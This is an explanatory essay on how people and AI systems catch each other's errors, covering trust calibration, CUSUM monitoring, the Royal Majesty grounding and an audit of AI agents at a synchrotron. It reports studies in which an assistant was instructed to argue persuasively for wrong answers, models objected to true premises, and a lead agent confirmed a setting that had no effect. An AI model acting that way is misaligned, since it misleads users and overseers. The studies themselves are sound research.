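A reported conflict between requirements is the most useful of these to the person, because the mistake may be in the instructions. But a report is a weak sign that the work will fail. Without SatisFix, the Luna agent succeeded on 47% of the tasks where it later reported a choice between conflicting requirements, compared with 41% of the others. Some reports also came from agents that were still undecided.

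SatisFix raised the Luna agent's success rate from 44.3% to 50.2%, averaged over four runs. The wording of the first message seemed to matter. With a direct question that didn't cast the agent as an adviser on the task, the success rate was 43.4%, the same as with no intervention. That comparison used one run of each version and found a difference of only seven tasks, so it needs repeating. If the result is confirmed, a person may learn more by asking an agent which instructions it would change than by asking whether it followed them.

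Agents also miss requirements that nobody wrote down. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 163 real requests for software changes. On average, each request left 4.5 important points unstated. For example, one described a program wrongly removing spaces when it imported one type of file, but didn't mention that the handling of another type had to stay the same. The agents completed an average of 31.5% of the tasks, and the most common main cause of failure was not working out the unstated requirements.

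### When agents ask

Agents could settle many of these doubts by asking the person, but they seldom do, as the *SWE-chat* logs showed. The danger of a mistake doesn't seem to prompt them to ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on vague instructions for running computer systems. They asked more often when it was unclear which item the user meant, such as which failed server to restart when several had failed, but not when the purpose was vaguer or a mistake could do more damage.

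The paper's explanation is that it's obvious what to ask when a target is missing, but not when the purpose is vague or the risk is large. The software around the model also affects how often it asks. One model asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex as in another coding program, possibly because Codex gives it a specific tool for asking the user.

*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that if agents got the information they asked for, their success rate on tasks with unclear goals would rise by about 15 percentage points. The information would do much less to stop them from breaking constraints.

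As with alarms, a high rate of asking means little without a measure of needless questions. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask when it is worthwhile, reports both. Its agent asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask on 84% of all instructions, vague and clear. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in how well they judged when to ask.

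The agent can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) counts this separately from asking and from showing no sign of noticing the gap. A statement like "I've assumed you mean the test server" takes a few seconds to read and lets the reader catch a wrong guess. But if acting on the assumption could delete something, the agent needs to ask first.

### When the person is right

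The user with the boiler may know that the 2014 invoice was for the old boiler. A model that uses the invoice date to correct the user is then wrong, and if it often makes mistaken corrections, the user will learn to ignore them, as clinicians do with false drug alerts.

Objecting too often is a risk because most of what users assume is true. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, checked 100 questions from real chats and found a false premise in about 13%. They also tested models on judging premises one at a time. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 96% of false premises about cancer but accepted only 31% of true ones. On simpler factual questions, it rejected 94% of false premises and accepted 76% of true ones. If 13% of the premises in each group were false, about 17% of its objections to cancer premises would be right,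 and about 37% of its objections to the simpler ones.

Among the methods compared, those that caught more false premises generally also wrongly corrected more true ones. Simply answering the question gave the best overall score when 13% of the questions had a false premise, although it rarely caught one. That score weights a needless correction and a missed false premise equally, which would be wrong for someone asking about a dangerous cancer treatment.

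Simply telling a model to be careful may not help either. Madiraju told one small model to label each question as one to answer, ask about or reject before replying. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%.

Developers ask their models to voice disagreement but leave most decisions to the person. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude can disagree with the people it works for, including Anthropic, but should do so by raising concerns in the conversation, proposing alternatives, asking for further authorization or declining to take part, not by deception or sabotage. Claude should also point out when a plan seems mistaken while respecting the person's right to decide. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says they should not change their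 position just to agree with the user.

In the boiler example, the model could mention the 2014 invoice and ask whether it is for the same boiler. It would then have to weigh the reply properly, and models can also give a user's evidence too little weight. Ma, Zou and colleagues gave a note containing the right information to models that had answered wrongly. Llama 3.1 8B corrected itself 61% of the time when the note came as a reference and 54% when the user presented the same words as their own opinion. The other three models showed the same pattern. A user who knows the boiler dates from 2017 would probably do better to attach the newer invoice than to repeat the date.

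## Noticing that a partner has become less reliable

A person who catches a machine's mistake can fix it, but one mistake is weak evidence that the machine has become less reliable. Suppose a translator finds a wrong date in a machine translation. The software may always have got one date in fifty wrong, or last week's update may have made it unreliable with dates. The translator will correct the date either way, but needs to reread the rest of last week's work only if the software has changed. To find out, the translator has to track errors over many cases. Someone who fixes each error and forgets it may never notice that errors have become more frequent. Likewise, software that checks a pharmacist's work could flag each slip without detecting that there are three times as many at the end of a night shift.

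### The cumulative sum test

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, is a standard way to detect such a change. The user first chooses two error rates, the machine's usual one and a worse one that they would want to know about, say 10% and 40%. A wrong answer is four times as likely at the worse rate (40% against 10%), and a right answer is only two-thirds as likely (60% against 90%). After checking each answer, the user adds the natural logarithm of the ratio for that answer, called the log-likelihood ratio, to a running total. This is 1.39 for a wrong answer and −0.41 for a right one, in units called nats.

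If the total would fall below zero, it goes back to zero instead. If it reaches a threshold, the test raises an alarm. In symbols,

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + ln[P(result | worse rate) / P(result | usual rate)])

When the total reaches the threshold of 4.6 nats (the natural logarithm of 100), the results since the last reset are at least 100 times as likely at the worse rate as at the better one. In this example, the total passes the threshold at the tenth case.

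| Checked case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's answer | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Total | 0 | 1.39 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 1.96 | 3.35 | 2.94 | 4.33 | 3.92 | 5.31 |

The reset prevents earlier good results from offsetting a recent decline. Without it, 200 cases at the usual error rate would bring the total to about −45. If the machine then started getting 40% of its answers wrong, the total would take about 145 more cases to return to zero. The test also gives false alarms. With this threshold, there will be about one for every 860 checked cases if the machine's error rate never changes. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but real changes slower to detect.

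Once the machine's error rate has risen to 40%, each checked case adds an average of 0.4 × 1.39 − 0.6 × 0.41, or about 0.31 nats of evidence. Reaching 4.6 nats therefore takes about 15 checked cases. If the person checks only one case in five, it takes about 74 cases in total, and by then the machine has made about 30 errors, 24 of them in unchecked cases. People check less when a machine has seldom failed them, so over-trust takes longer to correct.

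Imperfect checks slow detection further. If a check finds only half of the errors, the person sees the error rate rise from 5% to 20% and needs about 33 checks to detect the change, which takes 165 cases if they check one in five. Even with perfect checks, a small rise in the error rate, from 10% to 15%, takes about 375 checks to detect with the same confidence, more than most people would do or remember.

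A hospital can pool the checks of all its doctors, which makes small declines easier to find. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applied CUSUM to the share of cancers a model found, and it detected a lasting drop quickly with few false alarms. But pooling can hide a decline that affects only some patients. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) raises this concern about average performance figures, and adds that clinicians often evaluate models in use by hand and only occasionally.

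Pooling doesn't help if nobody knows yet which answers were wrong. According to *Validation is not enough*, a hospital typically learns days or weeks later whether a patient had sepsis. In mental health, outcomes can take months or years. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health model whose performance declined. When a detector received the true outcomes without delay, it raised an alarm soon after the decline began, but with realistic delays it raised none before the simulation ended. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes tracking disagreement between models instead, which doesn't require knowing the outcomes. Like any comparison of answers, this method misses errors that the models share.

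### A heart-sound system that failed in steps

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice a steep decline in an AI system's accuracy. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of a supposed AI system. The instructions gave its accuracy as 96%, but the researchers had set its answers by hand so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally none.

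Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half answered first and could then revise, which Schlicker and colleagues expected to help them override the AI's errors.

| Recordings | AI right | Participants right, with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11–20 | 60% | More often than the AI, but less often than people judging unaided |
| 21–30 | 50% | More often than the AI, but less often than people judging unaided |
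| 31–40 | 0% | 58% (AI's answer first: 65%; own answer first: 52%) |

The AI was wrong about all of the last ten recordings, so the participants' 58% accuracy on them is also the rate at which they caught its errors. Random guessing would have scored 50%, and anyone who had realized the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite of its answer.

Answering first didn't help. That group's first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so people lost accuracy by replacing right answers with the AI's wrong ones. The dermatologists described earlier, who had also answered first, mostly kept their right answers. The 12-point gap in the last block could be chance, because each group had 24 people and scores varied widely. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that answering first does harm, but better evidence that it can't be relied on to help.

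After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said so. No group worked with an AI whose reliability stayed the same, so we don't know how many people would have reported a decline even if there had been none. Participants' average trust fell only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

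Most participants missed the AI's fall from 90% accuracy to zero, but they had little evidence of it at first. The AI's error rate initially rose from 10% to 40%, as in the CUSUM example, a change that takes about 15 cases to detect if someone knows the right answers. The procedure included no step in which participants learned the right answers, so they could only compare the AI's answers with their own. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time and errs independently of the AI. The two would disagree on 30% of the first ten recordings and 45% of the next ten, and a change that small takes about 92 cases to detect with 100-to-1 confidence. In the last block, they would disagree on 75%, and about 11 such cases would be enough, so a physician who had kept count would have had good reason for suspicion by the end.

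Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have lowered the later scores. The last block also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong, and this could have confused people whatever the AI answered. But the group that answered first had the same mismatched material before seeing the AI's answer, and their first answers did not become significantly less accurate. The AI's wrong answers therefore probably caused most of the drop in accuracy. A real system's accuracy would seldom collapse within 40 cases, and a physician at work would know more about the patient than one recording reveals.

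### What feedback changes

If the physicians' main problem was that nobody told them the right answers, people who do learn the answers should do much better. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, right or wrong.

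In the third of the four experiments, about half of the 420 students had conversations with the assistant and the rest got one-line hints. In a student's first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. Only some students learned the right answer after each conversation. The last question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued against that answer. The table gives the share of students it persuaded to switch to the wrong answer.

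| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students relied much less on the assistant that had misled them. Without feedback, its record made no significant difference.

Students without feedback had caught some of the errors, though. When they disagreed with the assistant in the first four conversations, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. They resisted about half of its false arguments, but they judged each argument separately and were no warier of the assistant on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to decide that the assistant is unreliable.

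Feedback didn't fully protect people who were unsure of their answer. The first experiment ended with a question on which each student had little confidence. By then the assistant had given four wrong answers in a row, each followed by the correct one, yet it still persuaded 61% of the students. About 40% would have been expected to switch by chance because they were so unsure. These students rated the assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so many of them relied on an assistant they did not trust. They were also about equally inclined to think that it had made honest mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them. The difference matters for what a person does next, because more information might fix an honest mistake but not a deception.

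The students had only five short conversations and earned nothing for right answers, so people with more at stake might learn faster. Outside the study, assistants don't usually argue for whatever answer a researcher assigns.

Doctors can also fail to learn from feedback. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (July 2026) asked doctors to decide whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the doctors immediately saw whether the patient recovered. In both experiments, the labels were unrelated to how patients responded to the drug. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug was useless.

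| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug that worked (105 doctors)** | | | |
| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Judged effectiveness, 0 to 100 | 70 | 51 | 50 for both |
| **Useless drug (118 doctors)** | | | |
| Share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Judged effectiveness, 0 to 100 | 68 | 47 | 0 for both |

The doctors got feedback after every decision but still rated the drug as more effective for patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive. Their treatment choices may have misled them. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 19 recover, but treated only 17 of the others and saw about 12 recover. The recovery rate was 70% in both groups, but someone who remembers the number of recoveries rather than the rate will think the label was right.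 Treating nearly everyone in a group also leaves few untreated patients for comparison. In the second experiment, doctors who gave the useless drug more often tended to think it worked better, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Any one doctor could have seen a misleading run of patients, because with so few in each group, gaps of 14 points or more between the recovery rates would be common by chance. But those gaps would favor each label about equally often, so chance can't explain why the average over more than a hundred doctors so clearly favored the AI's labels.

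It is less clear whether this is a problem with AI in particular. The same team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public. It described the labels as the work of an AI only in the later experiments with doctors, which also differed in other ways. The doctors' views of the AI's reliability did not predict how often they gave the drug. The experiments also gave them no reason to suspect the labels, and Vinas and colleagues think doctors might have weighed the outcomes more seriously if they had known that the system was experimental.

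People may also learn more from feedback than they report. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed 7,200 decisions by 240 people. After each decision, participants learned whether an AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, the estimate didn't change. But a single result often justifies only a small change. Someone who thinks an AI is right 80% of the time, and gives that belief as much weight as ten past cases, should move to 82% after a success and 73% after a failure. If they round to the nearest ten, they will still report 80% after a success. Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged estimate may hide a small change in belief.

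### Blaming oneself for the machine's decline

When a person and a machine start to disagree more often, the person can't tell from the disagreement alone which of them has got worse. The physician in the example above would disagree with the AI on 45% of recordings if the AI's accuracy had fallen from 90% to 60%, but also if the physician's own accuracy had fallen from 75% to 56%. Someone who has just read that the AI is 96% accurate may well conclude that their own accuracy has fallen.

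In the heart-sound experiment, the physicians who answered first became less confident in their first answers over time, although those answers remained about as accurate. This confidence also fell earlier than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves rather than the AI.

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, found that whether people accepted an AI's suggestion depended on their confidence in themselves, not in the AI. People often blamed themselves for bad results, lost self-confidence, and so relied even more on an AI that was performing poorly.

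Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalyzed chess data from the same research. In one group, the AI gave good advice on 80% of the first 20 problems and 20% of the last ten. Just before the change, people's final moves were right 70% of the time. That fell to 21% over the next five problems, almost exactly the AI's own rate, then rose to 33% over the last five. The moves people chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable decline, so they had not become worse at chess. People were starting to adapt, but only about four of the 48 who had played well enough before the change for their recovery to be measured regained 90% of their earlier level within the ten problems.

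Telling people that the software has changed would give them another explanation for a run of bad results. They seem to need one, since *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes research in which users often kept trusting a model after an update made it worse.

### Giving up on a useful system

People can also lose trust too fast. Anthis and colleagues discuss algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a fairly simple algorithm after seeing it make even minor mistakes, and judge it more harshly than they would a human adviser. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* describes a related finding, that trust in automated systems is hard to build and easy to lose quickly because failures affect it more than successes do.

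Part of this imbalance is reasonable, because a single failure by a very reliable system is more informative than a single success. In the CUSUM example, a wrong answer adds 1.39 to the total and a right one subtracts 0.41, so one error outweighs three successes. For a machine whose usual error rate is 1%, with 4% as the worse rate, one error outweighs about 45 successes.

Someone who abandons a machine after its first error is using far too low a threshold for judging it unreliable. A machine that is right 90% of the time has an 88% chance of making at least one mistake in its first 20 cases. If the person is right only 70% of the time alone, abandoning the machine means 20 fewer right answers in every hundred.

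The last experiment by Jones and colleagues supports the idea that people hold errors against a machine more than against a person. Participants learned the right answer after each conversation. A language model persuaded 90% of them on the last question if it had been right all four times before, but only 55% if it had been wrong twice. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Errors reduced the model's persuasiveness far more, but even with two errors it was about as persuasive as a person with none. The human advisers knew less about the questions and may have explained even right answers badly, so a good record may not have helped them much.

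People didn't abandon the diagram tool that Anthis and colleagues tested, either. Their bids to use it started low and fell only gradually. Success earned 50 cents, so a try with a tool that succeeds nine times in ten was worth 45 cents, but people bid 27. When the tool had failed five times in ten, a try was worth 25 cents and they bid 21. They undervalued the tool most when it was working best, though some of the caution was sensible because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves and could get them wrong.

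Trust may not recover when a system improves. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports that people's trust depended on an automated system's initial reliability and did not then rise or fall with it, even when people got immediate feedback on their own performance. A person who has stopped using a system altogether gets no feedback on it, so they may never learn that the next version fixed the fault.

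## Errors that arise between the person and the machine

A team's results can get worse even when the person and the machine each perform as well as before. Suppose an accountant enters $1,500 as 1,500 in a budget spreadsheet that a colleague has just switched from dollars to thousands of dollars. The budget now shows $1.5 million. Testing the accountant and the program separately would find no fault, because the accountant typed the right number for a sheet in dollars and the program handled it correctly for a sheet in thousands.

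A mode error occurs when a person gives a command that would be right in one mode, or configuration, of a machine while the machine is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, describes it as a breakdown of the human-machine system. It requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input depending on its mode.

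*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, recounts the crash of an Airbus A320 into a mountainside on its approach to Strasbourg in January 1992. French investigators found that the pilots had confused two modes of one control, which accepted either an angle or a speed of descent and displayed the two almost identically. The pilots wanted to descend at 3.3 degrees but entered 3,300 feet per minute. At 140 knots, for example, a 3.3-degree path loses only about 820 feet per minute.

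A machine can also change modes by itself. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) uses the term "automation surprise" for cases where the automation surprises a crew by what it does or fails to do. From simulator studies, surveys and incident reports, the paper concludes that the risk is greatest when the machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction, people have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing.

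Woods and Sarter also found that crews generally discover such a misunderstanding from the aircraft's unexpected behavior, not from the displays. For example, the aircraft may fly past the point where it should have started to descend, and by then the crew may have little time to recover. Most of these misunderstandings do no serious harm, so accident reports cover an unusual minority. But investigators examine accidents far more thoroughly than harmless incidents, which makes it possible to trace the assumptions on each side.

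### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On June 9, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The next night it ran aground off Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, as the cruise line had configured it to do. Dead reckoning estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The estimate didn't correct for the wind and current, which pushed the ship off course by about half a mile an hour on average.

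The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second, displaying the letters SOL and DR in small type, and marking its position data as invalid. It could also have set off a louder external alarm, but the installer hadn't connected one. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat, so the officer could easily miss the chirp and the letters.

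The autopilot kept steering by these positions because its software didn't read the "invalid" mark. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had expected any device using the data to check the mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank data, stop transmitting or repeat the same position. The industry's data standard had no agreed way for a receiver to signal that it had switched to dead reckoning. But the standard did include the "invalid" mark, and the NTSB concluded that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to read it.

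The autopilot also had an alarm that sounded if its own dead-reckoning position differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 meters. But once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning too, both calculations used the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed almost exactly however far the ship drifted. This was an extreme case of shared error. Drifting at half a mile an hour, the ship would have been more than 200 meters off course within a quarter of an hour, but the alarm stayed silent for the remaining 33 hours.

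The officers apparently took the silence to mean that the GPS was working. They had some reason to, because earlier losses of signal had usually set off the alarm and made the map on the radar screen jump around, and neither happened on this voyage.

They also had several ways to find the error that didn't depend on the GPS.

| Signal | What it could have revealed | Why it didn't stop the error |
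|---|---|---|
| Loran-C, a navigation system that uses radio stations on land | The ship's true position | The officers treated it as a backup, and the autopilot could not compare two receivers |
| Depth alarm | Shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | Someone had left it at 0 meters, the setting for harbors, instead of the usual 3 |
| First buoy of the shipping lane | The buoy was not there | A different buoy appeared on the radar at about the expected time and place |
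| Second buoy of the lane | The buoy was not there | The second officer told the master, the ship's captain, that he had seen it |
| Lookouts' reports | Unfamiliar lights, then blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing |
| Radar | Nantucket Island | The second officer had reduced its range from 12 miles to 6 |

The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS with Loran-C twice on the last afternoon and found them about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, the ship was about 14 miles off course by then. The NTSB found no evidence that Loran-C had malfunctioned and concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

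The mix-up over the first buoy was partly bad luck. The chief officer probably saw a buoy that marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the shipping lane. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he didn't think he needed to, because the GPS showed the ship on course. When the second officer took over at 8 p.m., the chief officer didn't mention that he had identified the buoy only by radar. Knowing this might have made the second officer more careful when the next buoy failed to appear.

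At about 10:20 p.m., the ship suddenly veered to one side and then the other, which finally alarmed the second officer, as Woods and Sarter's account would predict. The ship ran aground five minutes later.

### When everyone leaves the checking to someone else

The master had the officers plot the ship's position by hand every hour, repeatedly asked whether they had seen the buoys, and came to the bridge to check the chart and the radar map. But the officers took the hourly positions from the GPS, and the radar map also used the GPS position. The second officer testified that he had reported the second buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The chart, the map and the buoy reports all depended on the same GPS receiver, though they must have looked to the master like separate confirmations.

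People can also skip a check because they believe someone else has done it or will do it. The master said that he hadn't compared the position with the GPS or Loran-C himself, partly because his officers had reported both buoys. The officers relied on the alarm to warn them of bad GPS data. Each manufacturer also expected the other's equipment to make a loss of satellite data obvious.

Diffusion of checking, in which each reviewer relies on the other to catch errors, can make two reviewers worse than one. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the cases they examine. If they work alone and examine every case, they miss 20% of errors. If a second, equally good reviewer joins and each examines only half of the cases, chosen at random, each catches 40% of all errors. Together they miss 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. A manager who sees two signatures on every file would probably assume that both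 reviewers examined every case and expect them to miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

The NTSB listed the probable causes of the grounding as the officers' overreliance on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them properly, flaws in the design of the system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. Woods and Sarter argue that such accidents are failures of coordination between people and machines, and object to blaming them on either human error or too much automation. They also warn that knowing how an accident ended makes it easy for reviewers to pick out the clues that mattered.

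That warning applies well to the letters on the GPS display. The officers knew what the letters meant, but they had seen them many times during brief losses of signal and may have learned to pay them little attention. The warning applies less well to the second buoy. About 40 minutes before the grounding, the second officer said that he had seen it, though he knew he hadn't. This was a false report rather than a misunderstanding, and it took away the master's best chance to find the error.

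### One scientist and five AI agents

The NTSB had to use testimony and a few instrument records to reconstruct what the crew believed. AI agents exchange written messages, so researchers can follow their misunderstandings in more detail. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-Ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) audits three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory's synchrotron, a machine in New York that produces intense X-rays.

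One scientist directed five AI agents that ran on Claude Code. A lead agent passed the scientist's requests to four specialists, which operated the instrument, analyzed the data, chose where to measure next and plotted the results. Their main task was to map how tiny rods had arranged themselves in a thin film. The work took more than 50 active hours over three sessions.

An AI model searched the transcripts for every message that showed an earlier statement or action to be wrong, then traced who had introduced, caught and fixed each error. The audit found 392 corrections.

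Between 59% and 68% of the corrections, depending on the experiment, involved at least two participants. One participant made, caught and fixed the error alone in only 7% to 13% of them. The first figure doesn't mean that most of the errors arose between participants. If one agent misread a number by itself and another agent pointed out the mistake, the correction still involved two participants.

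The audit also found that 32% to 41% of the corrections needed only clarification. Someone had misdiagnosed a problem, misread a result or made a mistaken claim about a setting, and nobody had to change any code or configuration. Such an error can still do harm if people act on it. The Royal Majesty's officers acted for a day and a half on a mistaken belief about what mode a device was in.

Adding up the counts from the three experiments shows who caught whose errors. The table leaves out 36 corrections for which the audit couldn't identify who had introduced the error.

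| Who made the error | Errors | Caught by whoever made it | Caught by the scientist | Caught by the lead agent | Caught by another specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 2 | – | 14 | 5 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 88 | 27 | – | 75 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 39 | 26 | 66 | 14 |

Agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 errors. These were mostly slips, such as giving the wrong data folder or a value off by a factor of ten. The scientist caught 53 of the agents' 335 errors, or 16%.

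These figures cover only the errors that someone noticed, because unnoticed errors left no correction in the transcripts. Catch rates therefore can't be calculated from the audit. If the agents made another 335 errors that nobody caught, for example, the scientist caught only 8% of the total.

The 16% of errors that the scientist caught included some that could have ruined the experiment. In one case, the scientist noticed that the measurements were concentrating on areas where the rods stood upright, when the team was supposed to study rods lying flat. The lead agent and the agent that chose the measurement points then found a bias in how the program selected those points. In another case, the scientist saw that the software had reported the rods' orientation at places where the X-ray data contained no valid peak from which to calculate it.

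Luthra and colleagues suggest that the scientist and the agents complemented each other. The agents often diagnosed problems by reading code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made physical sense. As a result, one member of the team often detected an error and another diagnosed it. According to the audit, the scientist made only one fix across all three experiments.

But the division may depend more on what each was looking at than on what each could detect. Agents can also read plots. In one measurement, the scientist noticed an extra peak that the analysis agent's first program failed to find. The agent then looked at a plot of that measurement and neighboring ones, saw roughly where the peak was, and wrote a second program that located it.

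### Lost context

An AI model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session outgrows the window, the software compacts it, replacing earlier messages with a shorter summary. The agent may then lose a detail that the rest of the team assumes it still has, much as the second officer never learned how his colleague had identified the buoy.

This may have happened in the second X-ray experiment. The lead agent's context window was a fifth as large as in the other two experiments, and the software compacted it 21 times, compared with once or twice in the others. The specialists caught 43 of the lead agent's 73 errors in that experiment, or 59%, compared with 30% and 25% in the others. Many of these errors were statements about the specialists' own programs, so the specialists were well placed to correct them. The scientist caught only four of the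 73.

Luthra and colleagues offer the smaller window only as a possible explanation. The second experiment also had a different scientific goal, and no one repeated it with a larger window. Still, the pattern suggests that someone who asks a lead agent about another agent's work after a long session would do well to also ask the other agent or look at its files.

The rest of the audit needs similar caution because it covers one scientist at one facility, working with one agent system. Another scientist might check more or less. The labels also came mostly from an AI model. When Luthra and colleagues had two models from another developer recheck every correction, including who had done each step, one model fully agreed with 84% of them and the other with 79%. A human annotator agreed with 18 of a sample of 21. Among the corrections that both models confirmed, 58% to 70% involved several participants,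 almost the same share as before. That result seems fairly robust, but any single cell in the table could be off by several errors.

### Confirming a setting and confirming its result

In the third experiment, the team set the minimum distance between measurement points to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. But the scientist noticed in a plot of the measured positions that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The agent that chose the points then corrected its program.

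The lead agent reported the setting's value correctly but didn't answer the scientist's real question, which was whether the instrument would now measure more closely spaced points. A correct setting can have no effect if another part of the program ignores it, rounds it or still uses an old copy. Someone who hears "the minimum step is 0.01 mm" can easily assume that the change has worked.

To confirm that a change worked, the team has to look at what happened afterward and know what would count as evidence of failure. A minimum step of 0.01 mm allows closer points but doesn't require them, so widely spaced points alone would have been little evidence that the new setting had failed. Points that all fall on a regular 0.05 mm grid are much harder to explain if the setting is working.

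The scientist didn't need special expertise or private information to see this. The agents' own files recorded the position of each measurement, so an agent could have checked the spacing with a few lines of code. Luthra and colleagues argue that teams can often automate operational checks like this one, but often still need a person to judge a scientific interpretation. The minimum-step error supports the claim about operational checks. Noticing that the team was measuring the wrong arrangement of rods is closer to judging an interpretation, because the instrument was working and the data were real.

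A check on the result must use evidence that the error hasn't affected. The Royal Majesty's officers plotted the ship's GPS position every hour and found it on the planned route each time. But the autopilot was steering to keep that GPS position on the route, so the plot would have looked right wherever the ship really was. To find out whether the ship was on course, they needed to check the water depth, the Loran-C or the lights on the shore.

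## Testing and improving a team's ability to catch errors

A hospital can find that its nurses and its AI system each perform well in separate tests and still not know what will happen when the nurses use the system. Suppose the AI often misjudges one kind of patient that nurses working alone nearly always get right. The nurses may still miss the AI's errors, because seeing a wrong answer can change what they conclude. Separate tests would not reveal this, since the nurses would not see the AI's answers.

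### Nurses with good and bad predictions

In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods describe their 2025 study, which tested nurses and an AI together. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten real intensive care cases, some of which the AI predicted well and others badly. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants always saw the patient's vital signs and lab results, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. They worked without AI, with the AI's estimate of the percentage chance of an emergency, with its notes on the relevant data, or with both.

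With the most accurate predictions, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. With the most misleading ones, they did 96% to 120% worse. The loss can exceed 100% because the measure is how well the ratings separated emergencies from other patients. If nurses working alone gave emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 3, a gap of 4 points, a 100% loss would mean that both groups got the same average rating. A 120% loss would mean that emergencies were rated 0.8 points lower than other patients on average.

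The notes did little to protect people from a bad prediction, even when the data highlighted in the notes didn't support the prediction. Rayo told the university that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

Averaging the results would have hidden this. Suppose an AI predicts very well for 95% of a hospital's patients and very badly for the other 5%. Using the middle of each range, the average effect is 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 108, a gain of about 52%. A manager who saw only that figure would buy the system without learning that nurses could no longer tell which patients in the 5% were in danger.

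Most of the participants were undergraduates, and each saw only ten cases, so the results for the worst predictions probably rest on a few patients. Unlike the participants, a nurse on a ward could also look at the patient. The study shows how people respond to very bad predictions, but a hospital would still have to find out how often its own system makes them.

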